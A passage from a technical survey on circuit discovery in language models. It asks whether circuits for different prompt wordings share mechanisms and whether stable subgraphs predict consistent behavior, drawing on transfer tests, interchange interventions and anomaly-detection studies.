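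The paper concludes that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for IOI that are all active in normal operation, but its own figures make this doubtful. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy drops to 46%. So the second circuit can't do the task inside the model once the first is gone. Perhaps both depend on the 96 shared edges, or perhaps removing so many edges disturbs the second circuit's inputs. Learning which edges to keep is also a form of training, and it could assemble a circuit that solves IOI in a way the model never does. The result is good evidence that more than one circuit can reach high accuracy, but much weaker evidence that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for the task.

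Pruning can produce different circuits even when the model's computation is the same. If head C needs input from only one of heads A and B, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and then keeps the other. A small difference between two sets of prompts can also change which edge it keeps, by moving one edge's effect just above the threshold.

### A copying task with common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency to change the input without changing the task. In their copying task, a prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts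 for each condition in five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

Word frequency seemed to matter when circuits were compared by structure alone. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands. This gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models, and its confidence interval excluded zero in each. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the rarest band contained 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band.

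Most of the variation, however, came from repeating the extraction. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same band. Across the five models, a circuit extracted from one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band as on its own (ratios of 0.990 to 1.017). So circuits that share only about a quarter of their edges can perform about equally well.

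The edges that recurred in all five conditions were not enough to do the task. In Pythia-1.4b, they reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed 99% or more of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. ACDC had apparently kept different redundant edges in different conditions, so a strict consensus like the one in CIRCUS would have discarded most of what is necessary for a working circuit.

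Bayat Makou and colleagues call the pattern phantom specialization, meaning that circuits look specialized for one condition but work about as well on the others. To measure it, they begin with the edges common to all five conditions, add edges from the circuit for band b, and record how much accuracy rises. If it rises by Δ(b, b) on the same band and by Δ(b, b′) on another condition b′, the transfer efficiency is

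TE(b) = (mean of Δ(b, b′) over the other conditions) / Δ(b, b)

A transfer efficiency of 100% means the added edges raise accuracy equally on all bands, and a value near 0% means they raise it only on the band they came from. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the same band and 0.733 on the others, so transfer efficiency was 97%. It was lowest in Pythia-70m, at 81%.

The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but the test seems to have added every edge outside the common core, including edges that three or four conditions share and that we would expect to transfer. In each of the five models, the rise on the same band equals the whole difference between the core and the full circuit, even though the paper reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The high values are good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but they don't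 isolate the effect of the edges unique to one band.

### When transfer works better in one direction

The average also leaves out a large difference between the two directions of transfer. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. Rare words may be harder for any circuit, and the circuits for common words are smaller, so the lower accuracy does not necessarily show a failure to transfer.

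A made-up example shows how to separate these effects from specialization.

| Circuit extracted from | Accuracy on rare words | Accuracy on common words |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Common words | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Transfer here is 0.95 in one direction and 0.75 in the other, but the two circuits average 0.85 both on their own words and on each other's. Specialized circuits would average higher on their own words. The first circuit is better on both kinds of word, and both circuits do better on common words, so neither is specialized.

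In the actual experiment, this same-band advantage was between 0.016 and 0.029 and was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros and was not significant when they used averages. Neither check is convincing. The three largest models could hardly do the task when activations were replaced with zeros, so there was little advantage to find. In those same models, the advantage was larger than before when averages were used, at 0.05 to 0.07, but too variable to be significant. Some specialization therefore remains possible, though it would be small by any of these measures. EAP-IG, which selected largely different edges, also gave a same-band advantage of at most 4.6 percentage points.

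The models' answers stabilized later for rare words (after 78–90% of the layers) than for common words (after 61–72%), a difference the circuits don't show. The same edges can evidently support a computation that finishes earlier on some inputs than on others.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A circuit can also pass a transfer test because the test leaves too much of the model intact. In an edge-level evaluation, only the circuit's own edges carry their normal activations. In a source-level evaluation, every component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation ablates the other 49 and source-level evaluation ablates none of them.

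The difference was large in the copying task. The core common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level, depending on the model. Measuring at source level inflated accuracy by 0.22 in Pythia-70m and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b, where the core was nearly perfect at source level but performed very poorly by itself.

When circuits from different prompts are compared, source-level evaluation treats two circuits with the same source components as identical, even if their edges are entirely different, so transfer between them can't fail. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most earlier comparisons of circuits across tasks and prompts used source-level evaluation. Such comparisons can show that the same components matter, but not that the same connections do.

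### Swapping internal states between bands

Transfer tests depend on which edges ACDC selected. Interchange interventions avoid this dependence by copying an internal state from one prompt into another and checking whether the output changes as expected. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token, for example from a prompt with rare words into one with common words. If the two states are interchangeable, the model should output the first prompt's target.

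In the four models above 70 million parameters, swaps changed the answer to the new target in at least 94% of cases for every pair of bands. Swaps between bands worked about as well as swaps within a band, with a difference of at most 0.004. Swaps in the first three layers never changed the answer to the new target, which shows that the test could fail.

However, these results come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By then, the residual stream at the last token mostly contains the answer, so two quite different mechanisms that produce the same answer could pass this test. A swap in the middle of the computation would be more informative. For example, previous-token heads write information that induction heads later read. Swapping that information between a rare-word and a common-word prompt, while adjusting for the different words,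 would test whether this step has the same form in both.

### The same tests on agreement and on two known routes

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the transfer tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are" after a subject and a second noun of the opposite number. They extracted another 75 circuits. In the three frequency bands they could match for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

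Some patterns from the copying task did not recur on this task. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the better direction of transfer reversed in four of the five models. This supports the view that the earlier asymmetry came from circuit size. Only Pythia-410m had a significant same-band advantage, of 0.019. The researchers didn't repeat the interchange interventions on this task, so the evidence that frequency leaves the computation unchanged is less complete than for copying.

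Finding no difference means little unless the tests can detect one that exists. The positive control used ten small transformers trained on a task with two known routes to the answer. Each prompt begins with one of two cues. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. After the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the last token in a table memorized during training.

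Seven models learned both rules. In six, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall of the memorized table, while ablating MLP blocks impaired recall but not copying. The researchers established this before extracting circuits. ACDC circuits for different routes had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated extractions of the same route. Transfer efficiency between routes was −0.056, so the edges specific to one route slightly reduced accuracy on the other. Each circuit's accuracy on the other route was 0.577, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing between the two rules' answers.

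The control shows that this combination of ACDC and transfer tests can find a large difference, but not how small a difference it can find. One route in the control depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks, whereas two wordings of a question are more likely to differ in a few heads or in the inputs to those heads. A control with two routes through different sets of attention heads would be closer to that case.

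### Variants of a task that fail to transfer

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made a larger change than word frequency by rewriting the sentences. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including IOI in the passive voice and IOI with labels such as "Person X" in place of names. They extracted an EAP-IG circuit for each variant from up to three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), keeping 5% of the edges. They then tested 136 pairs of variants at edge level in both directions.

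To test whether the circuit Cᵢ for variant i transfers to variant j, they compare it with j's own circuit on the same prompts:

Δ(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here f is faithfulness and Dⱼ is the set of test prompts for variant j. Both circuits are tested on the same prompts and have the same number of edges, so a failure can't come from harder prompts or a smaller circuit. The transfer fails if Δ is larger than a noise floor estimated by resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 0.056.

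Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and seven in neither. Some of the failures were large. In one task, the prompt lists the object in each of eight boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of them. A circuit extracted from Qwen for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer and circuit overlap both decreased gradually with the distance between boxes. This looks more like a mechanism that changes by degrees than like two separate ones.

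The criterion probably counts too many failures. The noise floor accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the circuits, so a second circuit extracted from variant j might also fall short of the first. And because faithfulness can exceed 1, the criterion can count a failure even when the transferred circuit matches the model better, as when j's own circuit scores 1.2 and the transferred circuit scores 1.0. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms than the 86 that failed in one, because a one-way failure may only mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more.

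Successful transfer can also be misleading. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition problems and questions about boxes. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although separate circuits for the two tasks hardly transferred to each other (−0.17 and 0.12). Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. So if researchers extract a circuit from several wordings at once, its success on each wording doesn't show that the wordings share a mechanism.

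### Why no Jaccard cut-off separates the cases

The transfer results make it possible to check whether some level of overlap reliably indicates a shared mechanism.

| Circuits compared | Jaccard similarity | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two known routes, small transformers | 0.211 | Fails |
| Frequency bands, Pythia-1.4b | 0.366 | Works |
| Variants in the study by Rai and colleagues, neither direction | 0.45 (median) | Fails |
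| Copying with and without the ten extra words, Pythia-160m | 0.539 | Works |
| Variants in the study by Rai and colleagues, both directions | 0.54 (median) | Works |

A cut-off of 0.3 would count the variants that fail in both directions as the same mechanism, and a cut-off of 0.5 would count the frequency bands as different mechanisms. These comparisons use different models, tasks and extraction methods. A cut-off might therefore still work within one setup, but nobody has shown that one does.

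Correcting overlap for chance doesn't help predict transfer either. Given the circuits' sizes, the expected Jaccard similarity between random circuits is about 0.014 in Pythia-1.4b, 0.18 in Pythia-70m, and 0.026 in the study by Rai and colleagues. The frequency bands overlap about 26 times as much as chance in Pythia-1.4b and about four times as much in Pythia-70m, and both transfer well. The variants that fail in both directions overlap about 18 times as much as chance.

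### Swapping a subject's number between templates

A swap between templates is easiest to interpret when both contain the same information, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses such swaps to test a subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia-1b. They found the circuit in unfinished sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", where the next word should be "is". Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, attention head 13.7 carries this information to the end of the text, and eight neurons there raise or lower the probability of each verb form.

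The researchers ran one sentence while replacing the activity of these 18 neurons and the head with their activity on a donor sentence whose subject had the opposite number. They measured the effect as

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_opposite)

where G is how strongly the model prefers the verb form that fits the original sentence, G_swap is this preference after the swap, and G_opposite is the preference when the subject itself has the opposite number. A value of 100% means that the swap works as well as changing the subject.

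| Original sentence | Donor: prepositional phrase | Donor: subject relative clause | Donor: object relative clause | Donor: simple sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 84% | 97% | 95% | 59% |
| Simple sentence | 85% | 93% | 90% | 78% |

Swapping in activity from sentences with relative clauses controlled the verb in the other templates at least as well as swapping in activity from the same template did. This is strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swap happens before the model has chosen a verb and the researchers could predict its effect.

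Simple sentences, which have nothing between subject and verb, are an exception in one direction. Activity from the other templates works in them, but their activity reaches only 53–59% in the other templates. In a sentence like "The keys", the model predicts the verb from the subject token itself, so head 13.7 doesn't need to carry the number from one token to another. The model may therefore rely less on this head and give it a weaker signal. Yao and colleagues say the different structure of simple sentences is a likely reason for the circuit's somewhat weaker results on them, but they haven't tested this.

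Adding an adverb before the verb caused the clearest failure. G was 3.70 before the swap and −3.87 with the opposite subject. The swap lowered it only to 0.56, so the model still slightly preferred the original verb form. Sufficiency was (3.70 − 0.56)/(3.70 + 3.87), or about 42%. With five other changes, such as adding an adjective or a longer phrase between subject and verb, sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88%.

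Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the end may work only when the verb follows a noun directly. If so, the two kinds of sentence could share the neurons at the subject and the head but differ in the last step. One could test this by keeping the first two parts of the circuit and searching for other neurons that determine the verb after an adverb. For now, the result shows that a small change in wording can stop a circuit from working on a prompt, even when the circuit otherwise generalizes well.

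### The IOI clusters reconsidered

The copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues could not have detected the kind of difference that Franco and colleagues describe in GPT-2 small, where IOI circuits split by name order. Its finding that different circuits did the same work therefore need not conflict with Franco and colleagues' conclusion that different circuits reflect different mechanisms. ACDC keeps or cuts an edge at all token positions together, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not examine separate features or signals inside a component. When they transfer an edge to a new prompt, it carries whatever the model normally sends along it on that prompt, so an edge into head 9.9 could carry opposed signals on two prompts and still transfer perfectly.

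Franco and colleagues showed that the signals for the two name orders differ, but they ran no transfer test to see whether the signals for one order would fail on the other.

Rai and colleagues ran a partial test. They compared seven pairs of IOI variants in GPT-2 small, including one pair that differed only in name order, and none of the seven transferred in both directions. So the circuit for at least one name order did not transfer to the other. This is modest evidence that the two orders use different edges, because the noise floor does not include extraction noise and a one-way failure has several possible explanations.

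Wang and colleagues' swap between name orders can't show whether the model uses a shared position variable. Such a variable would explain why the model favored "John" after the swap, but so would a signal that means "attend to the second item of the pair", copied into a sentence that begins "Mary and John".

A decisive experiment would test whether signals from one name order work on the other. A researcher could use ACC++ on half of the prompts in each name order to extract the directions that control the name movers' attention. On the remaining prompts, the researcher would keep only the part of the name movers' input that lies along one set of directions and replace the rest with averages, trying each set on both name orders. If each set preserved the preference for the right name on the other order as well as that order's own set did, the clusters would be another instance of phantom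 specialization. If each set worked only on its own order, GPT-2 small would have two ways of directing the name movers.

Both sets need the same number of directions, because a larger set would preserve more of the input. The researcher should also extract two sets from separate samples of the same order, to see how much performance changes because of extraction alone.

### The tests in order

The noise baseline comes first because it takes little work and may make the other tests unnecessary. If graphs for two wordings differ no more than repeated graphs for one wording do, there is no structural difference to explain. The wordings could still differ in something the graph leaves out, such as the signals on an edge, so the baseline should use the finest unit the researcher can measure reliably.

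If the graphs differ by more than the noise, the next step is to run each circuit on the other wording's prompts. The test should use edge-level circuits of equal size and compare each transferred circuit with several extracted from the target wording. Each circuit should come from a single wording, since one extracted from a mixture may contain two mechanisms. Success in both directions means that either set of edges is enough for both wordings. It doesn't quite prove that the intact model uses the same computation, because ablation can make a prompt easier, as happened with S2 Hacking on the DoubleIO prompts. If only one direction works, it makes sense to add edges to the circuit that failed. Success after adding a few edges suggests an extra step, while continued failure as the circuit grows is better evidence of a different route.

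Interchange interventions can then test whether the model uses intermediate results in the same form for both wordings. The researcher has to choose a variable that both prompts contain, such as the subject's number, and write down the expected answer before making the swap. The swap should be made at a point in the computation before the model has computed the answer. If competing explanations predict the same answer, as they do for the swap of name orders in IOI, the result won't distinguish between them.

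A positive control shows whether these tests would have found a difference of the size in question. It needs two sets of prompts already known to use different mechanisms, preferably in the same model and with graphs built from the same units. For a comparison of two wordings of a factual question, one set could ask about facts the model recalls and the other about invented people whose names suggest a country. Saynova and colleagues traced these two kinds of answer to different MLP blocks. If circuits also transferred between these two sets, successful transfer between the two wordings would be weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

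## Whether a stable subgraph predicts consistent behavior

If two wordings appear to use the same subgraph, a developer would like to conclude that a model that behaved well on one will behave well on the other. There is decent evidence that stability correlates with accuracy, meaning that a model makes fewer errors where its circuit changes less from one kind of problem to another. A stronger claim is that the subgraph for a new prompt predicts whether the model gets that prompt right. There is some evidence for this, although the model's own uncertainty sometimes predicts errors just as well. Nobody has come close to showing the strongest claim, that a shared subgraph guarantees the good behavior will carry over.

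Most of the studies measure whether answers are correct. This isn't quite the same as consistency, because a model can also be consistently wrong.

### Circuit stability across kinds of problem

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, reasons that a model with one procedure for a whole task should generalize better than a model with a different procedure for each kind of input. To measure this, Sun divides a task into subtasks and scores every edge e on each subtask s:

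cₛ(e) = E[L(M₋ₑ(x), y) − L(M(x), y)]

Here x is a prompt from the subtask, y is the right answer, L measures performance, and M₋ₑ is the model with edge e ablated. Sun compares the full lists of scores by Spearman's rank correlation ρ, so the result doesn't depend on a pruning threshold. A model is ε-circuit stable if

min_S E[ρ(cₛ, cₛ′)] > ε

where S is one way of dividing up the task, and s and s′ are two subtasks drawn at random, with common ones more likely. The minimum means that the worst division counts. A model whose circuit stays the same for longer numbers, but changes when an addition requires carrying, is unstable.

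In the first case study, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gave 64 subtasks. Sun linked subtasks whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.6 and found roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy on such mirrored subtasks sometimes differed by more than 20%. The number of groups depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.4 gives only one group, and most groups appear between 0.58 and 0.79.

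It is unclear whether low stability causes low accuracy or results from it. Sun's scores measure how much each edge affects performance against the right answer. Where the model mostly fails, these effects may be small and noisy, which would lower the correlation even if the model used one procedure throughout.

The second case study used Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Boolean expressions. Parentheses never change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, but Phi-1.5 used measurably different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuits again differed, but accuracy held up. Sun considers the difference appropriate here because parentheses can change the value. For example, "not (True and False)" is true, while "not True and False" is false.

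This weakens stability as a predictor, because a changed circuit accompanied failure in one case and success in the other. Sun needed to know the rules of logic to say which change was bad. It isn't obvious that a competent model should change circuits in the second case, since one procedure that respects parentheses would handle both kinds of expression.

In the third study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible, such as one about a soccer player scoring a touchdown. There was no natural way to divide these questions, so Sun split them at random into five subsets. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised both accuracy and the similarity of circuits between subsets. Sun acknowledges that random subsets aren't true subtasks, and that the comparison in some sense measures the variance of the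 edge scores. The result therefore shows that the scores became less noisy with chain-of-thought prompting, but not that the models had begun to use one procedure for different kinds of question.

### The same sums in numerals and in words

A more direct test changes only the format of a problem. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 sums in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each model and format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores at the last token. They scored each neuron by its effect on the model's own answer, right or wrong, which avoids the problem with Sun's scores.

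| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard similarity to the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | 1 |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Formats that shared more neurons with the numeral circuit had higher accuracy. Models with more overlap also did better on English sums (r = 0.75) and Spanish sums (r = 0.58), while the correlation for Italian was not significant.

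Above-chance overlap is also weak evidence of consistent behavior. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005. The similarity for the Italian circuits is about 14 times that, yet the typical model got more than 90% of Italian sums wrong.

De Varda and colleagues then tested whether the numeral circuit predicts success on single problems. For each problem, they added up the attribution scores of the circuit's neurons and compared the total, called the loading, with whether the answer was right. The correlation was positive and significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, with a median of 0.38. When the loading was low, accuracy was close to zero. When it was high, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. The absence of the usual circuit is therefore stronger evidence of failure than its presence is of success.

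Activation patching supported a causal interpretation. Copying the numeral circuit's activations from an arithmetic problem into the same problem with plus and minus swapped had a larger effect on problems the model answered correctly. This relationship was much weaker for random neurons.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the loading explained less of the variance in correctness on sums than a simpler signal, the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures the model's uncertainty. The gap was small in English (11.0% against 11.9%) but larger in Spanish (5.3% against 20.4%) and Italian (6.0% against 11.1%). The loading still added some information in all three languages, and it did at least as well as probes trained on numeral problems to predict correctness.

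*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a similar pattern for facts. On all six measures, the circuits for a short and a long answer were more alike when both answers were correct than when only one was. Some of that difference may come from the different words in a right and a wrong answer.

### Adding one irrelevant word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made a much smaller change, adding a single word to the end of each of 900 questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or an insult of one of three strengths. Seven models had to answer with a single token.

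Random words lowered accuracy in all seven models, although not significantly in Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 60.3% in GPT-5-nano, from 59.1% to 45.9% in Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 24.4% to 15.7% in Gemma-2-2B. Strong insults had similar effects in most models. The effects were smaller and mostly not significant when the models could answer freely, so part of the drop probably comes from forcing a one-token answer right after an odd word.

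To look for an internal cause, Shimgekar and colleagues made attribution graphs for each question with the different added words. They normalized feature activity in each graph and calculated how much each feature's activity varied across the graphs. They called the quarter of features that varied least "core" nodes and the quarter that varied most "variant" nodes. On the science questions, a strong insult lowered the average activity of core nodes by 39% and raised that of variant nodes by 163%. The influence of core nodes on the output fell from 3.40 to 2.58, while that of variant nodes rose from 0.86 to 1.46. The researchers suggest that added words divert computation from stable reasoning to pathways that are sensitive to wording.

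The split between core and variant nodes doesn't establish this. Variant nodes are defined as those whose activity changes with the added word, and many of the most active ones simply respond to that word, such as the features for "please", "banana" and various insults. A core node may be stable because it does the reasoning, or because it responds to something that never changes, such as the question's format. Changes in influence are better evidence because influence wasn't used to select the nodes, but these changes differ little between the groups. Influence changed by an average of 40% for core nodes, 45% for random nodes and 49% for variant nodes, and on the general-knowledge questions it changed less for variant nodes than for core nodes.

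The link to wrong answers is also indirect. The main analysis doesn't compare questions where the answer flipped with questions where it stayed the same. Of the three models with attribution graphs, Gemma-2-2B clearly lost accuracy in the main comparison, Llama-3.2-1B didn't, and Qwen3-1.7B wasn't included. A better test would find the core nodes using some of the added words, then check whether those nodes' activity under other added words predicts which answers flip.

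### Predicting correctness from a causal variable

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts model behavior on new prompts without comparing graphs. Its main method, counterfactual simulation, moves an intermediate result from a new prompt into prompts the model is known to answer correctly and checks whether the result still works there.

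In IOI, the intermediate result is the position of the right name, first or second. Huang and colleagues use interchange interventions to find the part of the residual stream that holds this position. Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the second of its two names. They copy the position information from this prompt into verified prompts with other names, and count how often the model then gives the second name in those prompts. If it usually does, the position information accounts for the answer, and the method predicts that the answer is correct. If it doesn't, the answer probably came from something other than the position information. The method can be used without knowing the correct answer to the new prompt.

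The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each with two changes chosen because they lowered the model's accuracy. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one change per task, and its confidence column gives the best of several scores based on output probabilities.

| Task and change | Model accuracy | Output confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
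|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, new template | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

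Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changed datasets and averaged 13.84% above earlier methods. This is the strongest evidence that knowing a mechanism helps predict behavior on unfamiliar prompts. The advantage is largest where researchers understand the mechanism well, as in IOI. On unchanged MMLU questions, which share little beyond their multiple-choice format, plain confidence did better (0.810 against 0.785).

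The method also needs a rule for reading the answer out of the model's text. A simpler version that scores only the first few tokens got 0.624 on the price task and 0.655 on the instruction task, no better than confidence. And someone has to propose the intermediate variable in advance, which is hard for the open-ended requests a developer would worry about most.

### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

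In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues assumed nothing about the mechanism. They tested a classifier of graph statistics on reasoning steps by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It detected wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.925 on synthetic arithmetic, compared with 0.765 for the best baseline, a score computed from the model's output logits. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.702, compared with 0.626.

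At these scores, the classifier raises many false alarms. A threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps also flags 37% of the correct ones in synthetic arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. The classifier also failed to transfer between tasks. Trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, it scored 0.570, below the output baseline. Trained on GSM8K and tested on Boolean expressions, it scored 0.458, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on each, so it seems to need examples of errors from every kind of task it will be used on.

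The result provides little evidence about reuse, because the statistics don't record which features two graphs share. They also include the probability and entropy of the next token, so part of the signal doesn't come from the graph's structure. Removing the statistics about the graph's connections lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.925 to 0.909.

Later results on error prediction are mixed. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Dai and colleagues trained a classifier on graphs of answers based on retrieved documents. On average over three datasets, it was 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer was correct. That baseline is easy to beat, and the comparison leaves out measures such as entropy. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures on public benchmarks in coding, mathematics and instruction following, with detailed attribution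 graphs for 23 of them. It found no graph property that sorted the failures into clear categories.

### How shared nodes can produce different behavior

GPT-2 small reuses every head of the original IOI circuit on the TripleIO prompts, yet Nainani and colleagues found that its average logit difference falls from 3.484 on ordinary IOI prompts to 1.227. This corresponds to a fall in the odds favoring the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. The model still prefers the right name, but a small further disturbance could change its answer.

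The inputs to the heads explain much of this, because the same head passes on different information when its input changes. An ordinary prompt repeats only "John", but when both names are repeated, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". It then sends the name movers a less clear signal about which name to avoid.

A subgraph can carry the same kind of information on two prompts and still lead to different answers, because the strength of its signals can differ. Suppose that on one prompt, one head adds 4 to the logit of the right name and another adds 1 to the logit of the wrong name, so the right name leads by 3. On a second prompt, the same heads add 2.5 and 1.5, so the right name leads by only 1. If a part of the model outside the graph also adds 1.5 to the wrong name on the second prompt, the model gives the wrong answer, even though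 the two graphs have the same nodes and edges.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested how well a circuit's preference between answers predicts where the full model will go wrong. An ordinary circuit had a median AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.894 for a circuit of the same size from a model trained to concentrate the behavior in fewer edges. Neither is a practical error detector, since the full model's preference defines the errors and would score perfectly. But the ordinary circuit's low score suggests that much of what determines errors lies outside small ordinary circuits.

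A subgraph can also recur without having much effect on the output. On Boolean logic, Li and Subramani found that most components recurred from one example to the next, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating a matched random set. Even a causally important component can work correctly on a prompt the model gets wrong, if the error occurs later and elsewhere. Huang and colleagues found early-layer representations that controlled the answer under intervention but hardly predicted correctness, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong.

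### What a safety argument could claim

Given these counterexamples, a verdict that two prompts use the same mechanism can't replace testing. It could support a statistical claim about how often the model showed the tested behavior on held-out prompts of a stated kind that received this verdict. The claim would cover new prompts drawn in the same way, but not prompts found by searching for ways to make the model misbehave.

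Existing formal results don't show that a stable subgraph predicts consistent behavior. *Certified Circuits* guarantees that the selected circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset, but the guarantee doesn't cover the model's answers. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proves that a model with perfect accuracy on shifted data must have preserved its circuits. It doesn't prove the converse, that preserved circuits ensure accuracy, which a safety argument needs.

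Sun's stability score is also weak for this purpose because it gives rare subtasks almost no weight. Suppose 99% of prompts belong to a subtask with one circuit and 1% to a subtask with an uncorrelated circuit. Two randomly drawn prompts come from the same subtask with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98, so the expected correlation is 0.98. The model looks almost perfectly stable, although it may be dangerous on the rare subtask.

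For safety, wrongly concluding that two prompts use the same mechanism is usually worse than wrongly concluding that they use different ones. A developer who makes the first mistake and skips the tests may not discover it until the model fails in use. The second mistake, which someone might have made with the word-frequency circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, leads only to some unnecessary testing.

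In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 new prompts use a different mechanism from the tested ones, and a comparison method misjudges 10% of prompts of either kind. It approves 8,910 prompts correctly and 10 by mistake, and sends 990 for tests they didn't need. The share of prompts with a different mechanism falls from 1% overall to about 0.1% among those approved. This is a useful reduction, but if the 10 mistakenly approved prompts include the ones that could do serious harm, those mistakes matter much more than the 990 unnecessary tests.

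De Varda and colleagues' asymmetry suggests a safer way to use circuit comparisons. A developer has good reason to test further when the usual circuit is missing on a new prompt, but finding the circuit isn't enough to conclude that the model will behave as it did before.

### Measuring false sameness on held-out prompts

The rate of false sameness is the share of prompt pairs with different mechanisms that a method classifies as using the same one. Measuring it requires pairs whose mechanisms are known to differ, as in a positive control. Mechanistic anomaly detection has a similar setup. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts from a trusted set of inputs on which a model behaves normally, and tests whether each new output comes from the same mechanisms as the model's outputs on that set.

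*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses models fine-tuned to behave one way for "Alice" and another for "Bob", so the difference is known in advance. It fits detectors to trusted Alice prompts and measures how well they separate Bob prompts from new Alice prompts. The same design would work for graph comparison, but the test should also include names that don't affect the model's behavior, because a method might detect the name in the prompt rather than the changed mechanism.

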